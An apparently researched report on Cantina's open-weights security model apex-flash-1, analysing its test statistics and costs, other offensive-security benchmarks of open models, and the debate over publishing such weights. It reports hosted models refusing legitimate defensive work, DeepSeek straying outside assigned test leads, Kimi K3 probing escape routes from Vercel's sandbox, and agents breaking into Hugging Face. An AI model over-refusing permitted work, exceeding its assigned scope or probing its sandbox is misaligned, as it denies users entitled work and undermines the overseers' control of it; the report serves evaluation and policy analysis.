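### The gaps between the scores

The three versions of a case involve the same flaw in the same software, so they are not independent. A model that understands the missing check in the expense app with the source code in hand has a better chance of exploiting it from outside too. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals in the table suggest. For apex-flash-1's score, the standard error with 60 independent tasks would be

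$$\sqrt{\frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{60}} \approx 6.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

If a model always solved either all three versions of a case or none, the test would in effect have only 20 tasks, and the standard error would be 10.5 points. The truth lies somewhere in between. With a correlation $\rho$ between versions of the same case, the effective number of tasks is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{60}{1 + 2\rho}$$

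A correlation of 0.5 would leave the equivalent of 30 tasks and a standard error of 8.6 points.

The intervals overlap heavily, but this alone doesn't settle whether one model is better than another. All three models attempted the same tasks, so a comparison between any two depends only on the tasks that one solved and the other didn't.

apex-flash-1 solved four more tasks than Flash. The best case for Cantina's training is that it gained four tasks and lost none. If the two models were in fact equally good, each of those four tasks would be a coin toss, and the chance of all four going the same way would be

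$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

Researchers usually want this number below 0.05. The evidence is weaker if the net gain of four includes any losses. For example, if the trained model solved ten new tasks but failed six that the original had solved, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time.

Opus and apex-flash-1 are only three tasks apart, so the lowest possible p-value for that gap is 0.25. Only the seven-task gap between Opus and Flash could pass the usual 0.05 threshold, and only if Flash solved at most one task that Opus failed. That calculation also treats versions of the same case as independent. The seven tasks could come from just three cases, and if all three favored Opus, the p-value would again be 0.25.

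The training probably did help, since Cantina trained the model on exactly this kind of task, but four tasks are too few to establish it. Opus's lead over apex-flash-1 could easily be luck, but the test doesn't show that the two models are equal. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from Opus being about 12 points worse to about 22 points better, and a 22-point lead would matter a great deal to a customer.

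A single run per model adds another source of luck, because a language model doesn't do the same thing every time. If a model always solves 30 of the tasks, never solves ten, and has an even chance on each of the other 20, it would solve 40 on average. But if Cantina ran that same model twice, the two scores would differ by four or more tasks about 27% of the time.

Other testers repeat their runs for this reason. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* averages three attempts per task. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a programming test on private company code, has only ten tasks but 640 scored runs across eight combinations of model and harness, or eight attempts per task for each combination. Repeating runs reduces the effect of luck, but ten tasks are still a small sample of programming work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which are unrelated to Cantina's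 Apex, list an error margin of about five points beside scores for long office tasks.

Cantina could have repeated at least the cheap runs. By its own estimates, ten runs each of apex-flash-1 and Flash would have cost about $69, less than the single run of Opus. Adding more tasks would have been even better. If the two cheap models disagreed on a fifth of tasks, a test would need roughly 350 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.7 points. The tokens would cost about $40, but most of the expense would be in building that many realistic targets and verifiers.

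### What the $2.38 covers

Dividing each bill by the number of tasks gives these costs:

| Model | Per task attempted | Per task solved | Per solved task, relative to apex-flash-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| apex-flash-1 | $0.04 | $0.06 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.08 | $0.13 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $1.24 | $1.74 | 29 |

Le Fil IA's figure of 31 is the ratio of the total costs. The ratio of costs per solved task is slightly lower because Opus solved more tasks. The cost difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, unlike the difference in success rates.

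The totals appear to cover all 60 attempts, so the cost per solved task includes the failures, which is the fair way to count. By contrast, Enclave's figure of $4.65 for DeepSeek's model covers only the runs that Enclave's benchmark accepted.

It is less clear which prices Cantina used. No hosted version of apex-flash-1 is known, so there was no obvious market price to apply, and Cantina may have used the price of Flash. One sentence can be enough to explain this. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition's programming benchmark, defines cost as the average spending per attempt at the providers' list prices, including public discounts.

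List prices at least fit Cantina's numbers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* gives Opus 5's prices as $5 per million input tokens, $25 for output and $0.50 for cached input. These are 33, 50 and 17 times Flash's prices. If Flash had used exactly the same tokens as Opus, its bill could therefore have been at most

$$\frac{\$74.68}{0.50/0.03} \approx \$4.48$$

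and it would have been that high only if nearly all the tokens were cached. Cantina's estimate for Flash is $4.56. If Cantina used list prices, Flash must have used more tokens than Opus, and about twice as many if most of the input was not cached. That is plausible for a weaker model that needs more attempts to get a command right.

Flash's price may also be a temporary discount. Doubling it would raise apex-flash-1's cost to $4.76, still about a sixteenth of Opus's. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), an independent test of finding and repairing flaws that crash programs, Opus 5 cost about 13 times as much per task as the base model, Flash, similar to the 16 times in Cantina's test.

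A company that runs apex-flash-1 on its own hardware would pay for the hardware instead of the tokens. At the $24 an hour assumed earlier for a server with eight H200s, $2.38 covers six minutes, which is probably too short for 60 investigations. If they took an hour, with many running at once, each solved task would cost $0.60, which is ten times Cantina's figure but still about a third of what Opus cost. The server could run for just over three hours before it cost as much as Opus.

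The estimates also seem to leave out Cantina's cost of training the model, building the harness and writing the verifiers. Customers don't have to pay for the training, since the weights are free, but they do need a harness and some way of checking the results. Checking takes people's time, and this can swamp the difference between the models. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends six minutes on each success. That adds $10 to both sides:

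$$\frac{\$1.74 + \$10}{\$0.06 + \$10} \approx 1.17$$

Opus is then only 17% more expensive per solved task, and a cheap model that produced even a few more false reports could cost more. The low price matters most when software checks the results, as in Cantina's test, or when a model searches many places that probably contain no flaw.

### Why the trained model cost half as much as its base

apex-flash-1 has the same architecture as Flash, and its bill was 48% lower. If Cantina applied the same prices to both, the trained model must have used far fewer tokens.

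Fewer failures could explain part of the saving, but not most of it. Failed attempts tend to be long, since the model keeps trying until its budget runs out. But apex-flash-1 had 20 failures and Flash had 24, so even if only failures had cost anything, apex-flash-1 would have cost just a sixth less. It must have spent less on similar tasks.

Two explanations seem likely. The training attempts ran in Codex, so the model probably makes fewer mistakes with that harness's tools. It may also have learned which guesses to try first. On the expense app, an untrained model might check the login page, the file upload and the password rules before it compares two users' receipts, while a model that has practised on 36 permission flaws might start with the receipts. If the training attempts had a token limit, GRPO would have encouraged this, because an attempt that ran out of tokens would have received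 no reward.

A simpler possible explanation is that a few very long investigations made up much of Flash's $4.56 bill, since investigations vary enormously in length. If Flash got stuck on three tasks and each cost ten times its average, those three would account for half the total. Per-task costs would show whether this happened.

If the saving is real, it may be the most useful result of the training. Solving four more tasks could easily be luck, but halving the tokens needed would let a customer investigate twice as many suspected flaws for the same money.

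### Thirty-one cheap runs against one expensive run

A customer could buy 31 runs of apex-flash-1 for the price of one run of Opus 5. SC Media says of cheaper models in general that defenders can run them repeatedly and may not need to wait for an open model that fully matches Mythos. The bug bounty company YesWeHack cites a similar argument by the security researcher LiveOverflow, who tested models on two previously unknown flaws in the program oauth2-proxy. If a large model finds a flaw 90% of the time and a small one finds it 50% of the time at a tenth of the price, the small one is the better buy, because four runs of it would find the flaw about 94% of the time for 40% of the price of one run of the large model.

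The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so that a second attempt at the same flaw has the same chance as the first. A pass@1 of 66.7% isn't enough to tell whether this is true of apex-flash-1, because the model could get that score in either of two ways. If it had a two-thirds chance on every task, two runs would solve 89% of the tasks and three would solve 96%. If it always solved the same 40 tasks and never the other 20, 31 runs would still solve only 40.

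Real models fall between these two cases, sometimes close to the second. Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a bug-fixing test by the technology site VentureBeat, which planted five kinds of bugs in a real program and gave each model three tries at each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cheapest of the four models, passed four of its 15 tries. If it had the same chance on every bug, it would have been expected to fix about three of the five at least once. It fixed two, because three of its four passes were on the easiest bug. None of the four models fixed the hardest, in which two errors hid each other. Semgrep's repeated scans with GLM-5.2 also missed most of the known permission flaws.

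Repeated runs also need a verifier to pick out the successful one. For a verifier to work on the expense app, somebody would first have to write down the rule that employees may see only their own receipts.

A mixture of the two models looks better than 31 runs of either. A team could run apex-flash-1 on all 60 tasks, then give Opus only the 20 that remained unsolved. On the results of this one test, the combination would have solved at least 43 tasks, because it includes every task that either model solved. At Opus's average cost, the bill would have been

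$$\$2.38 + 20 \times \$1.24 \approx \$27$$

or a little over a third of running Opus on everything. The leftover tasks would probably be harder than average and cost more. But even if they cost twice as much, the total would be about $52. This again depends on a verifier, since without one the team wouldn't know which tasks were unsolved. On real software it may not even know whether there is a flaw left to find.

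### Why Opus 5?

Apex-flash-1 came within three tasks of Opus 5, but this doesn't show that it is close to the best available model. Opus 5, released on 24 July, was not Anthropic's strongest model for security when Cantina published its results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that it "remains behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks". According to the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks, Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at security work and has improved at finding flaws, but it is substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

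Mythos 5 was open only to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 would have been an awkward choice because Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers the requests that Fable 5's safeguards block, so the score would partly have measured Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also costs twice as much per token as Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't consider Opus 5 more capable overall than Fable 5 (Buntz, 2026, *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks*).

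Cantina's comparison with Anthropic's models was going out of date by the time it was published. Specific Labs had already tested Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 among the models in the company's expanded programme for vetted security teams. If this is the expansion of 6 October, both models came out before apex-flash-1 or within two days of it. Cantina can hardly be blamed for leaving out a model that appeared while it was finishing its tests.

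OpenAI's Astra, the model at the company's "Critical" level, is also missing from Cantina's test, although Specific Labs tested it alongside Fable 5.1 in September.

Opus 5 was a sensible model to compare against for a customer who could not get special access. Its safeguards are the same as Fable 5's, except that they let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often because they usually lack the source. The exception suits Cantina's white-box tasks, but the black-box tasks and the demand for a working exploit could have triggered the safeguards.

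It therefore matters which version of Opus 5 Cantina tested. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program get a version with fewer security restrictions, and Cantina said in July that it was a member. If Cantina tested the ordinary version, some of Opus's 17 failures may have been refusals. In Vals AI's test, which counts refusals as failures, the later Opus 5.5 scored 75% with verified access and 55% without, a much larger difference than any gap in Cantina's test.

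The "High" setting probably didn't hurt Opus's score much. Opus 5 has five effort settings, which control how many tokens it uses on a problem, and "high" is the default. Anthropic recommends starting one step higher, at "xhigh", for programming and work with tools. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a programming test in which "high" scored 89.8%, the two more expensive settings about 88%, and "medium" 82%. Opus could have cost less than $74.68 at a lower setting, with some loss of accuracy.

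The harness could have made more difference. If all three models ran in Codex during the test, apex-flash-1 was using the coding agent it was trained in, while Opus was using one made by another company.

The comparison would have been more useful if it had included other inexpensive models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Enclave had called its best hacking model in mid-September. Apex-flash-1 is meant to work under a larger model's direction, so a buyer is more likely to be choosing between it and those models than between it and Opus 5. Cantina's reported results show that apex-flash-1 is cheaper than Opus 5 and probably somewhat better than its base model, but they give a buyer no reason to prefer it to DeepSeek's model.

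### Private tests and public benchmarks

Mulackal, Cantina's chief executive, favours private tests over public benchmarks. The main argument for them is that models learn from the internet, where the answers to public tests end up. Anthropic's experiment with 21 known bugs shows how much this could matter. Help Net Security reports that there were nine bugs that no model recognised when asked about them without the code. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered five of those nine during code review, or 56%. It found 15 bugs in total, so it must have found ten of the other 12, or 83%. Memory may explain part of the difference, but the bugs that models recognise could also be easier to find.

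Public benchmarks are also a poor match for what Cantina trained its model to do. Vals AI withholds the description of the flaw that CyberGym provides, which makes its test harder, but most of its tasks still involve memory errors and similar faults in low-level code. The test explicitly excludes web applications and identity systems, so a company that wants to measure how well a model finds missing permission checks has good reason to build its own.

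But keeping a test private doesn't solve the memory problem by itself, because the models' training data may include any flaws that were already public. Le Fil IA doesn't give the dates of Cantina's cases. The problem mostly affects the comparison with Opus. Flash and apex-flash-1 share the same earlier training, so any flaws Flash had memorized would probably have helped both.

The more serious objection is that outsiders can't reproduce the result. Cantina trained the model, chose the cases, wrote the verifiers and selected the competitors, and it sells security testing. Nobody else can check whether the verifiers were too lenient, or whether the 20 test cases are so similar to the 50 training cases that the test mainly rewards familiarity with Cantina's style of task. Neither problem would require dishonesty, and a company that writes both the training and test cases will tend to make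 them alike.

A public benchmark doesn't guarantee an independent check either. The Hacker News found that the public CyberGym leaderboard didn't list Microsoft's 95.95%, and that Microsoft hadn't disclosed the token use behind its claim of a 50% saving. With a public benchmark, though, someone else can run the same tasks to check a reported score.

A test can have some of the benefits of both. For their Fider test, Pedhapati and colleagues used recent flaws and listed the repairs, so readers can look up what the models had to find. Vals AI also uses newer flaws than CyberGym's, and runs every model in the same publicly available harness without internet access. After tightening its sandboxes and grader, it reran the test and warned that the old and new scores were not comparable. Cantina could publish a few of its 20 cases, or let an outside group run the whole set and report the results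 for each version.

Open weights also make Cantina's result easier to test than a claim about a private model. Outsiders can't rerun the 60 tasks, but they can give apex-flash-1 and Flash new permission flaws in the same harness, with several attempts at each. This would test whether Cantina's training makes a difference on software that Cantina didn't choose.

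## October to December 2026: how open models did in other security tests

By early December, nobody appears to have published an outside test of apex-flash-1, adoption figures or a vulnerability found with it. The only sign of use is that, according to Le Fil IA, volunteers had made compressed copies of the model within a day of its release.

Other testers did examine the two models that Cantina compared with apex-flash-1, as well as several open competitors. They found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, can match Opus 5 on web flaws at a few per cent of the cost. But GLM-5.3-Flash, the base of apex-flash-1, fell much further behind Opus 5 than it had in Cantina's test.

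### One hundred black-box labs

The most relevant results come from BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), updated on 25 November. The test uses 100 "labs", private practice targets that imitate websites and APIs. The models get no source code or hints, all run in the same harness, and may retry a lab once.

Each lab has four steps, and a model solves it only by proving all four. In the expense app, the steps might be to log in as Ben, open Ana's receipt, find a manager's approval code on it and use the code to approve a false claim. For each step, a verifier must observe the action, and the agent's log must contain the right proof for that copy of the lab.

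| Model | Labs solved (of 100) | Steps proved (of 400) | Total cost | Cost per solved lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, "High" setting | 22 | 178 | $923 | $41.97 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 21 | 168 | $33.42 | $1.59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 12 | 132 | $178 | $14.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 129 | $194 | $16.19 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 8 | 115 | $375 | $46.88 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open) | 8 | 102 | $36.13 | $4.52 |

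Flash solved 36% as many labs as Opus here, compared with 84% as many tasks in Cantina's test. A gap this large between the two models is unlikely to be luck. Even if Flash and Opus had no solved lab in common, two equally good models would split the 30 solved labs at least this unevenly only 1.6% of the time.

The all-or-nothing scoring explains part of the difference, since Flash proved 57% as many steps as Opus. If a model has the same chance at every step, a moderate difference per step becomes a large one over four:

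$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41 \qquad 0.6^4 \approx 0.13$$

The lack of source code probably explains more of it, because two thirds of Cantina's tasks included the code. Speed may matter too. Fourteen of the 20 ranked models averaged between 23 and 26 minutes per lab, which suggests a time limit, and Flash produced 56 tokens per second while DeepSeek produced 146. But Kimi was even slower and still solved 12 labs.

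This is bad news for apex-flash-1, unless Cantina's training helped much more with black-box work than its overall score suggests. An improvement in the same proportion as in Cantina's test would raise Flash's eight labs to about nine. Even doubling the score would leave it behind Opus and DeepSeek. Its cost per success in Cantina's test was 47% of Flash's, and the same saving here would give

$$\$4.52 \times 0.47 \approx \$2.12$$

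per solved lab, still more than DeepSeek's $1.59.

DeepSeek scored almost the same as Opus 5 at about a twenty-eighth of the total cost, which looks a lot like what Cantina claims for its own model. DeepSeek also solved 17 labs on the first attempt, the most of any ranked model. Its total cost was low only because its tokens were cheap. It used 4.66 billion of them, more than six times as many as Opus, and a company running the model on its own hardware would have to pay for all that computation.

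BB Arena left another 11 configurations out of the ranking because safety refusals had stopped them in more than ten labs. Opus 5 had no refusals. BB Arena also sells black-box labs for training AI models, and low scores help advertise the labs.

### Planted flaws in new web applications

DeepSeek's model also did best in a test that the Israeli company A Security published on 23 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company used ARENA, an open-source program that generates web applications, plants flaws in them and checks that the flaws work. It also adds realistic defences, such as firewalls and limits on the number of requests. A Security created the applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them.

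The company compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 with five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each model ran the same four-agent system and worked through the same 100 leads three times. A lead is presumably a suspicion to investigate, such as "the receipts page may not check who owns a receipt".

DeepSeek found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per validated finding. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, at $10.49. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also found 86%, and the other closed models did no better. The closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per finding.

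Each application contained 14 flaws, and a model that found 13 of them would score 93% while one that found 12 would score 86%, so the lead may be a single flaw. Only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once, so if each run covered just 14 flaws, DeepSeek must have missed the same one in all three runs. More runs of DeepSeek, however cheap, might never have found it.

The costs cover only the four agents that exploited the flaws. They leave out discovery, browser use, reporting, coordination and calls to an "advisor" model, partly because the advisor's configuration varied between runs. If these added $5 to every finding, the cheapest closed model would cost

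$$\frac{\$9.54 + \$5}{\$0.81 + \$5} \approx 2.5$$

times as much as DeepSeek, instead of almost 12 times. A Security also calculated GLM-5.3's costs from Z.ai's official prices but used its actual spending for the other models. It fixed DeepSeek to one provider after an earlier one had often switched to a fallback. A customer with a different provider could get a different bill.

DeepSeek strayed from its assignment most often, reporting findings outside the assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for every other model. This wouldn't matter to an attacker, but a company that allows an agent to test only its expense app could find it in the payroll system. Cantina intends apex-flash-1 to carry out assignments from a larger model, so it would be useful to know how often apex-flash-1 strays. Its published scores can't show this, because Cantina's verifiers check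 only the target's final state.

Although GLM-5.3's weights are public, it cost more per finding than Gemini in A Security's test and more per solved lab than Opus 5 in BB Arena's.

### An exploit the open models couldn't finish

Open models did much worse on two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs most websites. A researcher had found the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals, and they became public in October. Hacktron then gave five models a working exploit for one server configuration and asked them to adapt it to another. To prove the exploit worked, the models had to retrieve a file from an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia.

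| Model | Solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes | 3 h 28 min | $100.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | No | Over 20 h | $26.39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | No | Over 20 h | $4.15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | No | Over 18 h | $119.94 |

GLM-5.3 came closest, with an exploit that worked on a local copy but not on the remote target. DeepSeek and Kimi never completed the first stage.

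The test was small, with one run per model on one target. If every pair of the five models had been equally likely to be the two that succeeded, there would have been a one in ten chance that they were the two closed models. But Hacktron had a similar experience with several other difficult exploits, including attacks on Chrome and GitLab. Open models needed constant help with these and almost never produced a reliable exploit.

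The result is consistent with Anthropic's September test, in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. A model that succeeds occasionally will usually fail when given one long job. Open models have still improved a lot since July, when Semgrep's Dennison told SC Media that no open-weights model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits.

The open models' low prices were little help in this test. One Mythos run cost as much as 24 DeepSeek runs, but DeepSeek couldn't get past the first stage in 20 hours, so running it again was unlikely to help. Kimi also failed, and it cost more than Mythos because it processed more than 13 times as many input tokens.

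The PHP flaws are memory errors, which are not among the training categories Cantina lists, so the PHP results are weak evidence of how apex-flash-1 would do on a missing permission check. Hacktron considers finding and exploiting common web bugs "basically solved" for open models, and says DeepSeek V4.1 Flash competes with the best closed models at this. The PHP test is better evidence that buyers should not expect apex-flash-1 to exploit memory errors, even though Cantina says it can develop exploits.

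### Attacks on simulated networks

Open models sometimes do well on long tasks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes two tests that Vals AI ran on simulated company networks. In one, the model started from a company's public website, and in the other, it had to break into one company's network to reach another's. A DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks across the two tests. The best result was 81%, from the model that OpenAI offers to trusted partners under the Daybreak name.

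An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. DeepSeek was therefore about 6 to 23 times cheaper, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. This is a large saving, but smaller than Cantina's factor of 31.

In July, AISI had found DeepSeek V4-Pro especially weak at such attacks. The gap may have narrowed since then, but the two tests used different networks, and the models Vals AI tested followed multi-step instructions. These could make a long attack much easier by reducing the need to plan. Following instructions would also suit apex-flash-1's intended role as a worker.

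### What models remember

Labs that outsiders haven't seen, like those of BB Arena and A Security, avoid the memory problem in Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs. Those 21 are logic bugs, like the one in the expense app, and came from four widely used programs: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd (three) and Brotli (one).

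A model may answer as if it remembers a bug it has never seen, so the researchers also asked about bugs they had made up. Help Net Security reports that Sonnet 5 appeared to recall three of the real bugs, but it appeared to recall invented ones about as often. The three answers are therefore not evidence that it remembered the real bugs.

The researchers then compared this with what the models found by reading the code, without being told the broken rule:

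| Model | Bugs found (of 21) | Among the 9 that no model recognised | Among the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The newer models also did better on the nine unrecognised bugs, so memory can't explain all of their progress. Opus 4.5 recalled none of the 21 bugs, yet it found four of the 12 that some model recognised and only one of the other nine. This suggests that the recognised bugs were easier to find, although these numbers are very small and a model might use knowledge that it can't recall when asked.

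Anthropic tested only its own models, so these results don't show how open models compare. But the same check would be useful for Cantina's test. Cantina could ask Opus 5 and Flash about its 20 test cases, mixed with some invented ones, and publish the results without revealing the cases.

Memorized fixes can also distort tests of how well models repair code. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company threw out 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the project's own fix from training.

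However, models can fail to repair even familiar types of flaw in familiar code. Collinear AI built its repair test, CWE-bench, from known types of flaw in well-known open-source code, and says both were in the models' training data. The leading model still scored below 50%. In one task, three of four leading agents blocked the publicly documented ways of triggering a flaw but missed one that Collinear AI had added. *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) presented a new version with wider coverage on 3 November. Cantina's reported results don't cover repairs.

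### Three models, one shared finding

An open model that finds fewer flaws than the best closed one can still be useful if it finds different ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes a comparison by the security company Echo, published on 18 November. Echo used its own framework to have Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 examine the same three open-source packages. Of the 121 distinct issues they reported, 100 came from only one model, 20 from two models and one from all three.

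Echo then tested many of the findings that the models had rated high or critical, using automated attempts to prove them:

| Model | Findings that passed | Cost of three searches | Cost per passing finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 25 | $303 | $12.12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | $22 | $2.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | $30 | $3.75 |

On one package, GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that the other two missed. A team that could afford Mythos might still benefit from adding GLM-5.3 for another $22. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie warns that a defender who relies on one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another.

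The small overlap doesn't prove that the models have different strengths, because each ran only once. GLM-5.2's repeated scans in Semgrep's test also found different flaws, so three runs of one model might differ a good deal too. Some of the reports were probably wrong. Of the 55 findings that Echo tested, 42 passed, and no project maintainer had confirmed them. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw critical, Mythos rated it high, GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as intended behaviour, and the automated validation rated it low.

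GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, cost only $8 more than the open GLM-5.3 for the three searches. The costs reflect Echo's own terms of access to the models, but they suggest that a closed model isn't always much more expensive than an open one.

### Why the rankings change

The same models can do very well in one test and terribly in another:

| Model | A Security: flaws found per run | BB Arena: labs solved (of 100) | Vals AI's CyberBench | Hacktron: PHP exploit |
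|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 93% | 21 | 74% | Failed |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 86% | 8 | 72% | Failed |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open) | – | 8 | 68% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% or less | 12 | 76% | Solved |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | 5 | 78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 22 | 65% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 0 | 75% | – |

GPT-6 Sol came second of 48 on CyberBench and 18th of 20 in BB Arena. Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, came sixth on CyberBench and solved no labs. Opus 5 came 32nd on CyberBench and first in BB Arena.

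The type of flaw explains some of this. CyberBench mostly consists of finding and repairing crashes in low-level code, with the source available. A crash is immediate evidence of a flaw, but when a permission check is missing, the server just returns a receipt, and the model has to infer that the server should have refused.

Persistence also seems to matter. Haiku spent 2.5 minutes on each lab and GPT-6 Sol spent 5.9, while most models worked for about 25. BB Arena recorded no safety refusals for either, so they probably quit early or mistakenly treated the task as finished. Stopping too soon would hurt their results much more in a four-step attack than in a short task.

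The harness and the starting information can change the result even when the model and the flaws stay the same. Mythos 5 found 11 of Anthropic's 21 bugs by reviewing the code and eight by trying to prove the code correct. It found none when it directed the traditional techniques of fuzzing (feeding a program many varied inputs) and symbolic execution (working out mathematically which inputs trigger which paths through the code). When the researchers told it which rule was broken, its attempted proofs uncovered all 21, according to Help Net Security. DeepSeek likewise had leads to follow, and a system built for exploiting web flaws, when it scored 93% in A Security's test. In BB Arena, it had a general harness and had to find its own way in.

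Opus 5's rank on CyberBench is hard to interpret because Vals AI counts refusals as failures. Flash's 2.5-point lead over Opus there could also easily be due to chance, since the test has only 116 tasks. The cheap models with good scores included a closed one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 76% at $0.13 per task, less than half of Flash's $0.28.

A Security's test seems the closest to Cantina's, because it combined web flaws, specific leads and validated results. BB Arena's test is a harder version of Cantina's black-box tasks. In most of Cantina's test, a model has an application's source code, looks mainly for permission flaws and must prove what it finds. Neither A Security nor BB Arena tested that combination. Semgrep's test of IDORs supplied source code, but the models only had to report the flaws.

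Testing how apex-flash-1 compares on unfamiliar black-box targets would cost little. Flash's run through all 100 BB Arena labs cost $36, and apex-flash-1 has the same architecture.

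## The dispute over publishing weights with hacking skills

Anyone with the right hardware can run apex-flash-1 cheaply and unobserved, which helps both companies testing their own software and attackers testing other people's. Security professionals disagreed throughout 2026 about whether developers should publish such models.

### Why defenders want the weights

A company that runs a model on its own hardware doesn't have to share its code with a provider. Cisco makes this point about its small Antares models, which people downloaded 29,800 times within a month.

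Anthropic keeps its own weights closed, but its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some good evidence that privacy matters. The report accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One customer, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company, thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi and gave it internal code and working login details. If he had run a downloaded copy of Kimi on his own server, neither Moonshot nor Anthropic would have received them.

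Hosted models also refuse legitimate work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test using requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted users, completed 95.0%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

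F5's *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure, the hosted models Hugging Face first turned to refused its legitimate requests. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that OpenAI's new access programme solves this problem. It does so only for companies approved before an attack begins.

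Refusals are less of an obstacle for a company that has the source code. *Everything hackable will get hacked*, by the chief technology officer of the web hosting company Vercel, reports that every leading model Vercel evaluated except Fable 5 would do defensive security work. He suspects the models treat access to source code as a sign of good intentions. A hosted model would therefore probably look for the missing check in the expense app's code, but might refuse to prove the flaw by attacking the running app.

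Open weights also protect users from losing access, as Fable's customers did in June, and from unannounced changes. Max Justicz, co-founder of a robotics company, used GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's programme to find a severe flaw affecting the Ubuntu operating system, which took the model two hours. According to Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Justicz believes OpenAI has since "nerfed" the service, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. This is one user's impression, and customers have no old copy of a hosted model to compare with the new one, whereas a company with its own copy of the weights can repeat an earlier test on exactly the same model.

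Justicz spent about $5,000 to find several exploits, and Vercel spends tens of thousands of dollars on each full review of its most important code. CNA reports that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a way to give small security teams and open-source developers tools that a few closed providers would otherwise control.

In response, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. It also gives its security models to 16 approved partners, including Accenture and CrowdStrike, which use them on behalf of clients. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) explains that the clients receive the findings but never the model. This may suit a small company better than weights that need a server with eight H200s, although the company has to pay for the service and trust the partner with its systems.

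Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more broadly for openness, on the grounds that many people can find, confirm and fix a flaw in open software, while closed software depends on a single vendor. This argument applies only partly to model weights. Most Linux users want its security fixes, but an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests.

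### Why others object

Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the growing security skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports. A developer can't recall published weights, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that publishing them also makes it harder to monitor their use and update safeguards.

The remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, and these are often weak. Vercel's technology chief asked Kimi K3, an open model, to break out of the isolated environment that Vercel sells. It failed, but it investigated possible escape routes and built tools to test them. Vercel concludes that the model has no effective safeguards against helping with attacks.

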